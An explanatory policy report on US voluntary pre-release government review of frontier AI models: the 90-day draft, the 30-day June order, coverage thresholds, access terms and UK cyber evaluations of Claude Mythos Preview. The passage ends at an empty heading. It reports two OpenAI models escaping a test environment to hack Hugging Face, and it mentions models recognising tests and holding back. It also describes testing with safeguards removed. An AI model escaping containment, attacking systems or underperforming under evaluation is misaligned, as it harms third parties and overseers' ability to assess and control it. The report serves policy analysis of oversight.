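# Voluntary government review of AI models before release: the 90-day window and the chilling-effect objection

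## What voluntary pre-release review is and how the 90-day proposal arose

In voluntary pre-release review, an AI developer gives a government body access to a new model before releasing it more widely, though no law requires the developer to take part. Officials use this period, called the review window, to test the model and prepare for what it can do. In May 2026, President Trump was due to sign an executive order (a written instruction from the President to federal agencies) that would have set up such a review in the United States, with a window of up to 90 days. He called off the signing of this text (the May draft) on 21 May, hours before the ceremony. On 2 June he signed almost the same text as Executive Order 14409 (the June order), with a window of up to 30 days. Opponents of the May draft argued that even a voluntary review would slow American companies down, and by most accounts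 that objection stopped the signing.

### Frontier models and the stages of release

The model at the core of an AI system is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a developer fits to data and software then uses to produce text, code or actions. A frontier model is one that is among the most capable in existence. The frontier moves every few months, so the term has no fixed technical meaning, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, dismisses it as "tech jargon". Only a few companies train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The May draft and the June order both use a narrower category, the covered frontier model, whose cyber capabilities (roughly, its skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software) pass a threshold set by the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA).

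"Release" can mean any of several steps, and the later the step, the less a developer can undo if a tester finds something alarming. A developer usually starts by having its own staff use the model, often for research on the next one. It may then give access to selected partners. Next, it opens the model to the public through an app or a programming interface, but keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can still add safeguards or withdraw the model. Some developers also publish the weights, after which anyone can download and alter the model and nobody can recall it.

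The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets developers give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". A trusted partner is an organisation that gets a covered model early, for example to find and patch weaknesses in its own software. Public release comes later, although press accounts often describe the window as the last weeks before public launch. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, a report from the broadcaster NPR, describes it this way. A developer that used the full 30 days and then spent another month with trusted partners would release the model to the public about two months after first giving the government access. No clause restricts internal use in the meantime.

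### Testing by agreement and permission by law

Preclearance is a rule that a product may not be released until an authority has approved it. The familiar American example is the Food and Drug Administration's control of new medicines. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, cited it in May 2026 when he suggested that the administration would license AI models in a similar way. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media.

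Under voluntary testing, the developer decides whether to hand the model over at all and whether to release it once officials have reported what they found. A reporting duty falls somewhere between voluntary testing and a system that requires approval before release. The developer must provide information by law but doesn't need permission to release the model.

A President cannot replace voluntary testing with preclearance by order alone. Just Security argues that a permit scheme would need either a new law from Congress or authority under an existing statute, that the June order invokes no such statute, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt without statutory authority. The harder case is de facto licensing, where review is voluntary in law but developers cannot refuse it in practice. The federal government is a large customer and has other ways to put pressure on a company. Earlier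 in 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

Something close to de facto licensing may have existed before anyone signed an order. Drawing on other press reports, Kahn writes that by late May the White House was running "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for a single model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. He reports that the White House blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to the model on national security grounds, but he does not make clear how it enforced this.

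### From the 2023 commitments to the 2026 agreements

Federal involvement in testing began with voluntary safety commitments that President Biden's White House brokered with leading AI companies in July and September 2023. The companies agreed, among other things, to test their systems for security risks before release and to let outside experts test them. The law firm Crowell & Moring discusses this precedent alongside the voluntary arrangements of 2026 in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

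Biden then added a legal duty to report. His Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require developers to tell the federal government when they trained models above a set amount of computing power, and to share the results of their safety tests. Developers did not have to wait for an answer after filing a report. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

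In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the Commerce Department's new US AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under Trump. Both companies have since let it test models before deployment. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, cites this testing in arguing that the country needs no new regulator. Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in early May 2026. The announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website within days, according to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*, citing Reuters. The agreements seem to have remained in place, since *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) still described them on 26 May as the arrangement the executive order would have built on.

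In the same weeks, Kevin Frazier and Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, proposed a modest extension. Developers would share with CAISI any model that had materially new capabilities a few weeks before its public release, so that the government could identify threats and coordinate a response through existing channels. The James Madison Institute welcomed the idea because it required no legislation. A short voluntary window therefore had support among people wary of regulation before the argument over 90 days began.

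CAISI was poorly equipped for a larger role. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), receives, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Kahn adds that its staff do not necessarily see classified information and may lack the expertise in advanced cyber methods found in parts of the national security establishment. These limitations mattered little while the tests were mostly a courtesy between laboratories and a standards body, but they became much more important from April 2026.

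### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would limit the model's release because Mythos could find and exploit security vulnerabilities in software. The company shared the model with the US government and, under a programme called Project Glasswing, with a small group of American technology companies and financial institutions whose software underpins much of the internet and other critical infrastructure. NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public, said the announcement alarmed Washington and helped shift the administration away from its hands-off approach to AI.

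The model changed the argument because it gave early access a practical use. Owners who have the model before attackers do can find and repair flaws that attackers would otherwise use to break in. A government that gets a model weeks ahead of everyone else can patch its own systems and warn banks, hospitals and utilities. According to accounts ITPro collected, officials wanted time for the Pentagon to secure its networks and early access for operators of critical infrastructure. The window in the May draft was thus at least as much a head start for defenders as an examination of the model.

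Washington also could not rely on one company's caution. Kahn reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos on tests by OpenAI and UK AISI. OpenAI offered it through a "trusted access" programme less restrictive than Glasswing, and the government did not scrutinise that programme's expansion as it had scrutinised Anthropic's. No written rule governed how the government treated the two models.

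Officials agreed that something should be done but not on who should do it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led much of the response to Mythos. According to the *Washington Post*, as cited by Kahn, the Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep its lead on testing, while the intelligence agencies wanted to take over that job. The resulting draft put Treasury first among the lead agencies, gave the decisive technical judgement to the NSA, and did not mention CAISI.

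### The May draft and its cancellation

Officials from several departments spent weeks negotiating the order's wording. Politico reported that the White House began briefing AI companies on it on Tuesday 19 May. Axios reported that the window was 90 days, and CNN reported that some of the companies had asked for 14 days instead. Accounts relaying CNN's story do not name those companies. Kahn writes that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the voluntary system. Chris Lehane, who leads OpenAI's lobbying, also broadly backed the order, according to a Politico report cited in The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*.

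Reports from those days deserve some caution. ITPro, summarising several outlets, wrote that developers "could be forced" to hand over models and would have to offer access to their infrastructure, and that the Pentagon would run a new clearinghouse for security flaws. The text that later leaked does not compel developers to do anything, has no clause on infrastructure, and puts the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse.

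On the other side, Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other conservative figures signed a letter that week urging the President to require testing and approval of powerful models before release. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks from AI, published a poll of Republican voters on 22 May. It found that 79% favoured government testing before release and 87% favoured a power to block models that threaten national security. A poll from an advocacy group is weak evidence of what voters would accept in detail, but it helps explain why many in Washington thought the order was settled.

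On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to an Oval Office ceremony the next afternoon. Frazier and Rozenshtein recount that the White House cancelled about three hours before the start, when some executives were already in the air. Explaining the cancellation to reporters, Trump said that he "didn't like certain aspects of it", that the United States was leading China, and that he did not "want to do anything that's going to get in the way of that".

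The reasons for the decision are known mainly from unnamed officials, whose accounts conflict. The fullest account concerns David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as the White House's AI and crypto czar in late March. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and two other officials had briefed him on the draft, and he had signalled that he could accept it. Late on Wednesday he began to object, and on Thursday morning he called Trump without telling even his own staff. The Decoder takes the first part of this account from the *Washington Post* and the last from Politico, which cited a senior White House official. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary review would become licensing in practice, slow American releases and help China.

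The Decoder and Kahn also report calls from Musk and from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who both run companies that develop frontier models. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention only Sacks, who one official said "derailed it". Accounts differ on which day Sacks approached Trump. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, which also draws on Politico, says he raised the industry's concerns with Trump on Wednesday night.

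Some reports instead said the signing fell through because the chief executives could not come and planned to send deputies, an account Gizmodo also attributes to Politico. Poor attendance would explain a postponement, but not Trump's own remarks or the shorter window in the text he eventually signed, so the objections to the draft's content probably played some part. Only anonymous sources have described how much influence each caller had.

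### The two texts compared

Trump signed the order in private twelve days later. Gizmodo printed the leaked draft in full, so it can be compared with the signed version.

| Provision | May draft | June order |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose (Sec. 1) | Promote AI innovation and security in collaboration with the private sector | Same |
| Government cyber defence (Sec. 2) | Agencies harden federal systems; Treasury forms a voluntary clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days | Same |
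| Agencies in charge of model review (Sec. 3) | Treasury, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, with 60 days to act | Same |
| Consultation on standards (Sec. 3) | Director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Secretary of Commerce, acting through the Director of NIST |
| Threshold (Sec. 3(a)) | Classified tests of cyber capability; the NSA Director decides which models count as covered | Same |
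| Government access (Sec. 3(b)) | Up to 90 days before release to other trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Choice of trusted partners (Sec. 3(b)) | Developers and government collaborate | Same |
| Licensing (Sec. 3(c)) | Disclaimer of any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit | Same, word for word |
| Criminal enforcement (Sec. 4) | Attorney General gives priority to AI-enabled hacking and fraud | Same |

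The other differences are drafting edits, such as "United States" for "U.S." and a corrected paragraph number. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, highlighted the same two substantive changes. Its managing director Sean Cooksey, formerly counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter window a minor win for the technology industry but concluded that Sacks had "lost the war" because practically the same document became policy.

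The change concerning Commerce is the smaller of the two. The new wording adds the Secretary of Commerce, but the drafters had already included NIST, the Commerce agency that houses CAISI. Commerce still has only a consulting role, though it had wanted to lead. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe the draft as an extension of the CAISI agreements with an added coordination function. That description fits the draft's purpose better than its wording, since neither version names CAISI and both have the NSA decide which models are covered.

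The disclaimer did not change, and Sacks reportedly feared licensing even though the draft he objected to already contained that disclaimer. The clause is narrow and only bars anyone from reading Section 3 as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It does not bind Congress, stop a later President from writing a different order, or address informal pressure of the kind that Anthropic reportedly met over Mythos. Anyone worried about those things in May had the same reasons to worry in June, although the review window was 60 days shorter.

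Neither version guarantees developers much. The window is "up to" a number of days, but neither text specifies when it begins or what happens if it ends before the tests are finished. Both call for protecting a developer's confidential information and intellectual property. But both also include a standard clause that the order creates no right enforceable against the United States in court, so a developer could not sue under the order alone if officials kept its model for 40 days or its secrets leaked. The drafters left such matters to the voluntary framework that the agencies were to design with developers within 60 days.

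### The scheme in December 2026

The June order is still the basis of federal review, and participation is still voluntary. The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose the contents (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders could not tell, among other things, which models it covers. CAISI has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent leader. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Six companies signed a separate voluntary accord with Trump on 29 September, which relies on internal controls and outside auditors. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories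 agreed to hire those auditors by the end of the month (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill on 10 November that would make a 30-day NSA review compulsory (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers already reworking another frontier AI bill, the FRONTIER Act.

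## Deciding which models are submitted

Under the June order, a developer may start a review by asking the government whether a model in development counts as a covered frontier model. Officials then score the model's cyber capabilities on a classified benchmark (a secret set of tests) and compare the score with a threshold. The Director of the NSA makes the decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. If the model is above the threshold, the developer can offer the government access to it for up to 30 days; otherwise, the developer has nothing more to do under the scheme.

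### The coverage test

The White House text doesn't clearly assign responsibilities. Three agencies are to work out the threshold, and the NSA Director then makes "such a determination". Read literally, the Director sets the threshold, and no clause specifies who applies it to a particular model. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu reads the text as giving the Director both jobs and objects that nobody outside could catch a mistake. Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors and leaving the final decision with cleared agencies, and accepts that this would take extra time.

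Another difficulty is that officials can't score a model without running it, so they need some access before anyone knows whether the model is covered. Yet the order attaches its protections for confidential information and intellectual property to the later step, access to covered models. It also leaves open whether days spent deciding coverage count towards the 30. A developer would want both points settled in writing before giving officials any access.

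The drafters had a practical reason to build the test around hacking. Just Security argues that whether a model can exploit a software flaw is a fairly objective question, because either the model exploits a real flaw or it doesn't. Experts disagree much more about how to measure whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

The August framework seems to have added conditions. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), people briefed at the White House on 4 August said that a covered model must be closed-source (with unpublished weights), have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks, but that the last two conditions were not clearly defined. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), a *Wall Street Journal* report, gives a similar account. Its sources expected the test to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google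 but perhaps not Meta or Elon Musk's SpaceX, and thought that companies and officials might interpret "state-of-the-art" differently.

If the test covers only "state of the art" models, a model could drop out of review once a competitor overtakes it, even though it can still break into the same hospital network. A threshold fixed at a given level of skill avoids this problem but covers more models every year as the industry improves. Nobody outside the process knows whether the NSA applies a fixed threshold or compares models with their competitors.

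### Four possible triggers

A capability threshold is one of several ways to choose models for review. The main alternatives are the amount of computing used in training, a list of developers, and a test of whether the model can do something materially new.

| Trigger | When the developer knows | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | After testing a working model | Any model with the measured skill, however its developer built it | Risks outside the benchmark; skills the testers fail to bring out |
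| Training compute | Before training starts | Very large training runs by any company | Efficient models; gains made cheaply after the main training run |
| List of developers | At all times | Every release by the listed companies, trivial ones included | Newcomers and unlisted rivals |
| Materially new capability | After comparison with earlier models | Sudden jumps, in any field the test includes | Gains spread thinly over several versions |

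Compute is the easiest criterion to plan around because a company can estimate it before training starts. It is measured in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and the previous American federal threshold was 10²⁶ (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Engineers commonly estimate the total as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU threshold and just under the previous American one.

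A developer can also plan its training to stay just under the threshold. De Mooy adds that better algorithms produce equally capable models with less computing, and that inexpensive steps after the main training run, such as fine-tuning on specialised examples, can change what a model can do without crossing any threshold. She would use a public threshold as a first screen and follow it with tests for dangerous capabilities.

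No one in the administration has proposed a formal list of developers, but the August meetings came close to creating an informal one. Officials explained the framework to the companies they had invited, and the others had to guess what it involved. A list would become outdated as the important developers change. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released its Kimi K3 model in July, amid a wave of Chinese systems that rival the best American ones, according to *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

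Frazier and Ball's proposal for CAISI uses the test of "materially new capability", and whether a model meets it depends on what the model is compared with. GPT-5.5 might be a large advance over OpenAI's own earlier models, but it is nothing new compared with Mythos, which it nearly matched. The second model matters less for finding flaws if defenders have already used Mythos to patch them. It may still matter more for how many people can get the capability, because OpenAI gave access on easier terms.

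### Step changes and version updates

On the day Trump signed the order, David Sacks wrote on X that officials had agreed it would cover only "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities (eg Mythos)" and not incremental updates, such as the move from Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 (quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, 2026). The White House science office likewise posted that the government was not "conducting oversight of all new models".

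Sacks took part in the discussions, so his account is good evidence of what some of the people involved intended, but it isn't a rule. The order mentions only a threshold, not step changes or version numbers. If the NSA set the threshold near the level of Mythos, a weaker model such as Opus 4.8 wouldn't be covered under either the text or Sacks's reading. The two differ once developers make ordinary updates to models already above the threshold. The text covers all of those updates, while Sacks's reading covers them only if capability jumps again.

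Which models are submitted affects a developer's schedule more than the phrase "up to 30 days" suggests, because the window may apply once a year or to nearly every release. Suppose a company releases a model every two months, and one of the six each year is a real step change. On Sacks's reading, the company submits only that model, for up to 30 days. If all six meet the threshold, the windows add up to as much as 180 days a year, and officials may have several companies' models to test at once. Much of that time need not add delay, since the company can prepare a launch while officials test, but it has to fit a window into every release. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) notes that developers plan launches months ahead and coordinate them with other products and with customers.

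Developers may also get the answer late. The order lets them ask about models still "under development", but Axios reports that officials at the August meetings encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This timing makes technical sense because the final training steps can change a model's score. But by then the company may have set a launch date and made promises to customers. De Mooy argues that a developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether its model will face review.

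### Three releases

The decision is simplest for a new closed flagship from a leading company, which would probably meet all four triggers. The developer can run its own hacking tests to get a rough idea of the NSA's answer. The decision is harder for a company slightly behind the leaders. Its flagship might use more than 10²⁶ operations and still fall short of the state of the art, which would put it outside the scheme. The company may submit the model anyway if it is unsure whether the model meets the threshold. Ramkumar reports that industry executives consider it risky to skip the review, particularly if someone raises safety concerns afterwards.

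In the second case, a company leaves the weights almost unchanged but gives the model better tools, so that it can run code, scan a network and retry after a failed attempt. The update uses hardly any training compute and changes the version number only after the decimal point, so it would fall below a compute threshold, and Sacks's example suggests that it is exempt. The model's hacking score could still rise past the hacking threshold, but the NSA would see the gain only if it tested the model with those tools attached.

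The order refers only to "AI models", not the software around them, and the government has published nothing on how it runs the benchmark. De Mooy wants any scheme to detect material changes made after training, and warns that important capabilities increasingly come from several models working together. A workable rule would have the developer repeat its own hacking tests after each significant change and ask for a new decision if the score rises by an agreed amount, regardless of the version number.

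The third case is an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights. The June order does not exempt such models. The reported exemption comes from the unpublished August framework, so no public primary document confirms it.

The press evidence for an exemption for open models is strong. Axios and the *Wall Street Journal* reported it on 4 August. Politico's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy, and Bloomberg and CNN cited their own unnamed sources. These accounts mostly go back to the same day of White House meetings and may share informants, but five newsrooms are unlikely to have misunderstood the same point. The accounts differ on whose models are exempt. The *Journal* describes an exemption for American companies' open models, while Bloomberg's sources said that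 Chinese open models were also outside the tests.

The exemption for open-weight models may not last. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) says it applies "at least for now". Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP*, published in the conservative Daily Signal, that officials told companies they were considering adding these models.

A voluntary scheme loses little by leaving out Chinese models, because their developers had no reason to volunteer. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026); Qwen is a family of models from Alibaba. Another argument for the exemption is that reviewing only closed models can still give defenders a head start. Experts cited by CNN put open models only months behind the best closed ones, and defenders could use those months to patch the vulnerabilities a reviewed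 closed model found.

That defence fails if the most capable model is open or if defenders patch slowly. The exemption also treats identical models differently, since an American company could avoid review by publishing a model's weights instead of selling access to it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory review of both open and closed models, according to The Straits Times. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, a major American developer of open models, says open weights help security.

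### A threshold developers cannot see

Officials have reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Developers could train a model to do well or badly on published tests, and the questions might reveal which kinds of attack the NSA knows about. Semafor's *View* column argues that the framework's real use is to show the government what is coming, and that this knowledge is worth keeping private because it has offensive and defensive value.

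The case for hiding the threshold as well is weaker. De Mooy draws a comparison with export controls. For decades, the government has published the encryption key lengths and hardware performance figures that trigger those controls, while classifying its methods of assessment. The NSA could similarly describe in plain words the kind of hacking that makes a model covered, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. A developer could then build its own test for that skill and plan a launch around the result. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, likewise says in Mitchell's report that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but not to hide how the programme works.

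Secrecy also affects companies unequally. The order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company that has been through the process has some idea of the threshold for submission that a newcomer lacks. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that only the big companies have read the rules and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Nvidia, whose staff attended the meetings, was an exception, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The law firm McDermott warned clients in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) that the designation criteria could affect their competitive position.

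### Risks and uses outside the test

The order's benchmark measures only cyber capability, so a model could give expert help with a dangerous pathogen yet not qualify for review because it is poor at hacking. Axios's account of the framework mentions "national security risks," which might include biology, but Ramkumar's sources described a test of only cybersecurity and hacking.

Loss of control, in which a model acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it, only partly fits the test. In July, two OpenAI models escaped a closed testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Mitchell cites a Hugging Face analysis that counted 17,600 hacking actions over about four days. A cyber benchmark can show that a model has the skill for such an attack, but it doesn't measure whether the model will attempt one without being asked.

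The separate accord of 29 September has a wider scope, but it concerns the companies' own controls and does not widen the NSA's test. According to Crowell & Moring, its six signatories promised internal controls covering biological, chemical and cybersecurity threats, and measures to stop models from gaining unintended access to other systems. CNA reports that they have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for those controls in place.

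The Hugging Face attack also came out of a test, not a product launch, which points to the other gap. The window depends on a planned release to trusted partners, so a model used only by the company's own staff never triggers it, even if the model writes much of the company's code or helps train its successor. A developer may ask about such a model during development, but nothing in the order prompts it to do so.

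The August framework may briefly restrict internal use. Axios reports that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days, with secure storage and detailed access logs, but does not make clear whether these are the developer's employees or the government's. Even if they are the developer's, the limit would begin only when the review does, and the advice to submit models close to release delays the review. To cover earlier use, a scheme would have to begin review when a company first uses a model internally.

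## Giving access, testing the model and using the results

Once the NSA Director decides that a model is covered, the developer can offer the government access to it for up to 30 days. The two sides must first agree on how that access will work, which version officials will test and who may see the results. The June order leaves these terms to the August framework. Semafor wrote on the day of the White House briefings that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way, so CAISI's agreements with developers are the best public guide to what officials ask for.

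### Forms of access

The easiest arrangement is access through an interface. The developer gives the testers an account, and they send instructions to the model over a network while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Testers can start quickly, and there is no copy of the model on government computers that could be stolen. But every test question passes through the developer's servers, so running the NSA's classified benchmark this way could reveal the tests to the company.

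Officials can avoid that by running the model on government machines, or in a developer's facility that the government has cleared for secret work. They have to protect any copy of the weights they hold, and engineers may need days to get a very large model running properly on unfamiliar hardware. CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing in classified environments, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The high-security storage that Axios reported as part of the August framework also suggests dedicated machines, though not necessarily the government's own.

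This choice may eventually be avoidable. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI began working in March with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. Ideally, this would keep the questions from the developer and the weights from the testers. Neither organisation has shown publicly that this works for a classified test of a frontier model.

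Testers need access to the model both with and without its safeguards. Developers train their public models to refuse many hacking requests, and often add separate filters to block them. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. NIST says that developers frequently provide CAISI with versions that have reduced or removed safeguards for this reason. Testing the ordinary version shows how much of the model's hacking ability a customer could use and how hard it is to get past the refusals. If the ordinary version appears safe, that gives little assurance about what would happen if someone stole the weights, since a thief can remove the safeguards.

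Testers also want the reasoning trace, the working that many recent models write out before they answer. When an attempt fails, the trace may help testers tell whether the model misread the network, ran out of time, or recognised the test and held back. The trace is not a perfect record of how a model reached its answer, but it is often the quickest way to find out why a score is surprisingly low. Developers have a commercial reason to guard these traces, because a rival could use them to train its own model. The order mentions neither safeguards nor traces, so a developer and the government could agree on "access" and mean quite different things by it.

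Involving more people in a review brings in those who know how power grids or banks work, but it also means more people could leak what they learn. Under the CAISI agreements, evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, regularly gives feedback. Axios reported that various officials, rather than a single office, would take part in reviews under the August framework.

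### Protecting the developer's information

The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements under several headings but defines none of them. The table gives the ordinary meaning of each, with an example of a term a developer might ask for.

| Heading in the order | What it guards against | A term that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Release of trade secrets or launch plans, for example after a public-records request | Agreed markings and a promise to resist disclosure |
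| Cybersecurity | Spies or criminals breaking into the test systems and copying the weights | Machines with no internet connection |
| Insider risk | An official or contractor with permission to use the model who copies or sells it | A short access list and a log of every session |
| Intellectual property | Reuse of the developer's methods, or of the model's outputs, in someone else's product | A ban on training other models on the outputs |
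| Use | Officials using the model for something other than review, such as their own hacking operations | A list of permitted tests and a date for deleting copies |
| Nondisclosure | Testers telling a rival, a customer or a journalist what they saw | Written undertakings that outlast the window |

The law firm Jenner & Block considers these protections critical for developers. Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order*, name public disclosure requests and foreign espionage as the main dangers, and advise developers to insist on both legal and technical assurances before handing anything over. Legal promises alone would not be enough, because a contract may entitle a company to compensation after a leak, but nobody can take back weights that a foreign intelligence service has already copied. The danger is greatest with a version without safeguards, which is the one testers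 most need.

A developer also needs the promises in a separate agreement, because the order gives it no rights it can enforce in court. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, noted in June that the details were still open to negotiation and advised developers to scrutinise them before opting in. It added that a European developer might face objections at home about national security and control of data if it gave its best model to an American signals intelligence agency.

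Strict secrecy could delay fixes to other people's software. If the testers use the model to find a flaw in a common web server, its maintainers need to know about it quickly. A nondisclosure agreement that covered everything learned during the window could prevent the testers from telling them. The agreement therefore needs an exception for such flaws, and the order does not provide one.

### What a cyber evaluation consists of

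UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview are a good example because the institute published the design along with the scores. One of the two kinds of exercise it used was the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Scoring is simple because the model either retrieves the flag or doesn't. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

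Such a challenge tests one skill at a time, but a real attacker has to string many steps together across several machines. UK AISI therefore built a cyber range, a simulated network that a model can attack without harming anyone. The range, called The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and breaks an attack into 32 steps, from the first survey of the network to complete control of it. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish. The testers gave Mythos access to the network and told it to attack, so the exercise measured whether the model could carry out an attack on instruction, not whether it would try on its own.

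Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Unlike the count of full completions, the average distinguishes models that fail at the last step from models that fail at the start, and shows progress between models before any can finish.

UK AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones, because the simulated network had no defenders watching it and few of the tools that companies use to detect intruders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. On a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment, the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the test revealed little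 about its skill with industrial equipment.

Scores also depend on how much computing power the testers allow. UK AISI gave each attempt on the ranges up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos was still improving as it approached that limit. The testers expected it to do better with more tokens. A reviewer who set a lower limit might have seen no completed attacks and reported that the same model was less capable.

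It also matters which version of a model is tested. The UK AI Security Institute later tested a newer checkpoint (a version of the model saved later in its training) and reported in a separate post that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

With only ten attempts, chance could explain the rise from three to six. A model with a true success rate of 45% would finish three or fewer of ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. The first completion of Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement was real. Either way, a developer that submits an early checkpoint may get a reassuring result that no longer holds at launch. The simplest remedy is to repeat the main tests on the final version.

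### How much testing fits into the window

UK AISI published token limits and attempt counts for Mythos, but not how many days its testers worked. CAISI announced in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, without saying how long any of them took. The published results from these two programmes therefore do not show how long a thorough review takes.

The design gives a rough idea of the machine time needed. If a model processes 1,000 tokens a second, including text it rereads, an attempt that uses the full 100 million tokens would take about 28 hours. Ten attempts would take nearly 12 days if run one after another, but still about 28 hours if run at once. A developer that gives testers plenty of computing power could therefore help them more than an extra week in the window would. People must then read the logs and check surprising results, which is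 harder to speed up.

With 14 days, a team that already has its tests and a working connection to the model could run the tests several times and write a short report. It would have little time to recover if the connection failed for the first few days or a result made no sense. With 30 days, the team could also give the model better tools and rerun the tests, try to break the safeguards, and let the developer respond to a draft of the report. These estimates are based on the design of the tests, not on recorded times.

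A 90-day window would give a team time to build a new range or test a second checkpoint. UK AISI plans ranges with active monitoring and people who respond to attacks as they happen, which would address its biggest uncertainty about Mythos. But a team could build most of such a range before any particular model arrived. The institute attributed what it couldn't establish about Mythos to missing defences in its ranges and a limited computing budget, not to a lack of time.

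Security specialists interviewed by SC Media disagreed about the June order's 30 days. Klaas Meinke of the security company Hadrian thought 30 days was enough because the types of risk are already known and the tests are fairly straightforward once a framework exists. Diana Kelley of Noma Security said a 90-day review could be useful as one checkpoint, but that the risks keep changing after release as customers connect a model to their own data and systems. John Watters of iCOUNTER was less interested in the number of days than in what reviewers measure. He wanted them to measure how much faster a model lets attackers work, as well as what it can do.

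These are opinions about test design, not measurements of how long tests take, but they are reasonably consistent. A month may be enough to run known tests on a finished model. But no window before release can cover every system that customers will later attach to the model, so Kelley's point mainly supports testing after launch as well, which CAISI's agreements already allow.

### Turning findings into patches

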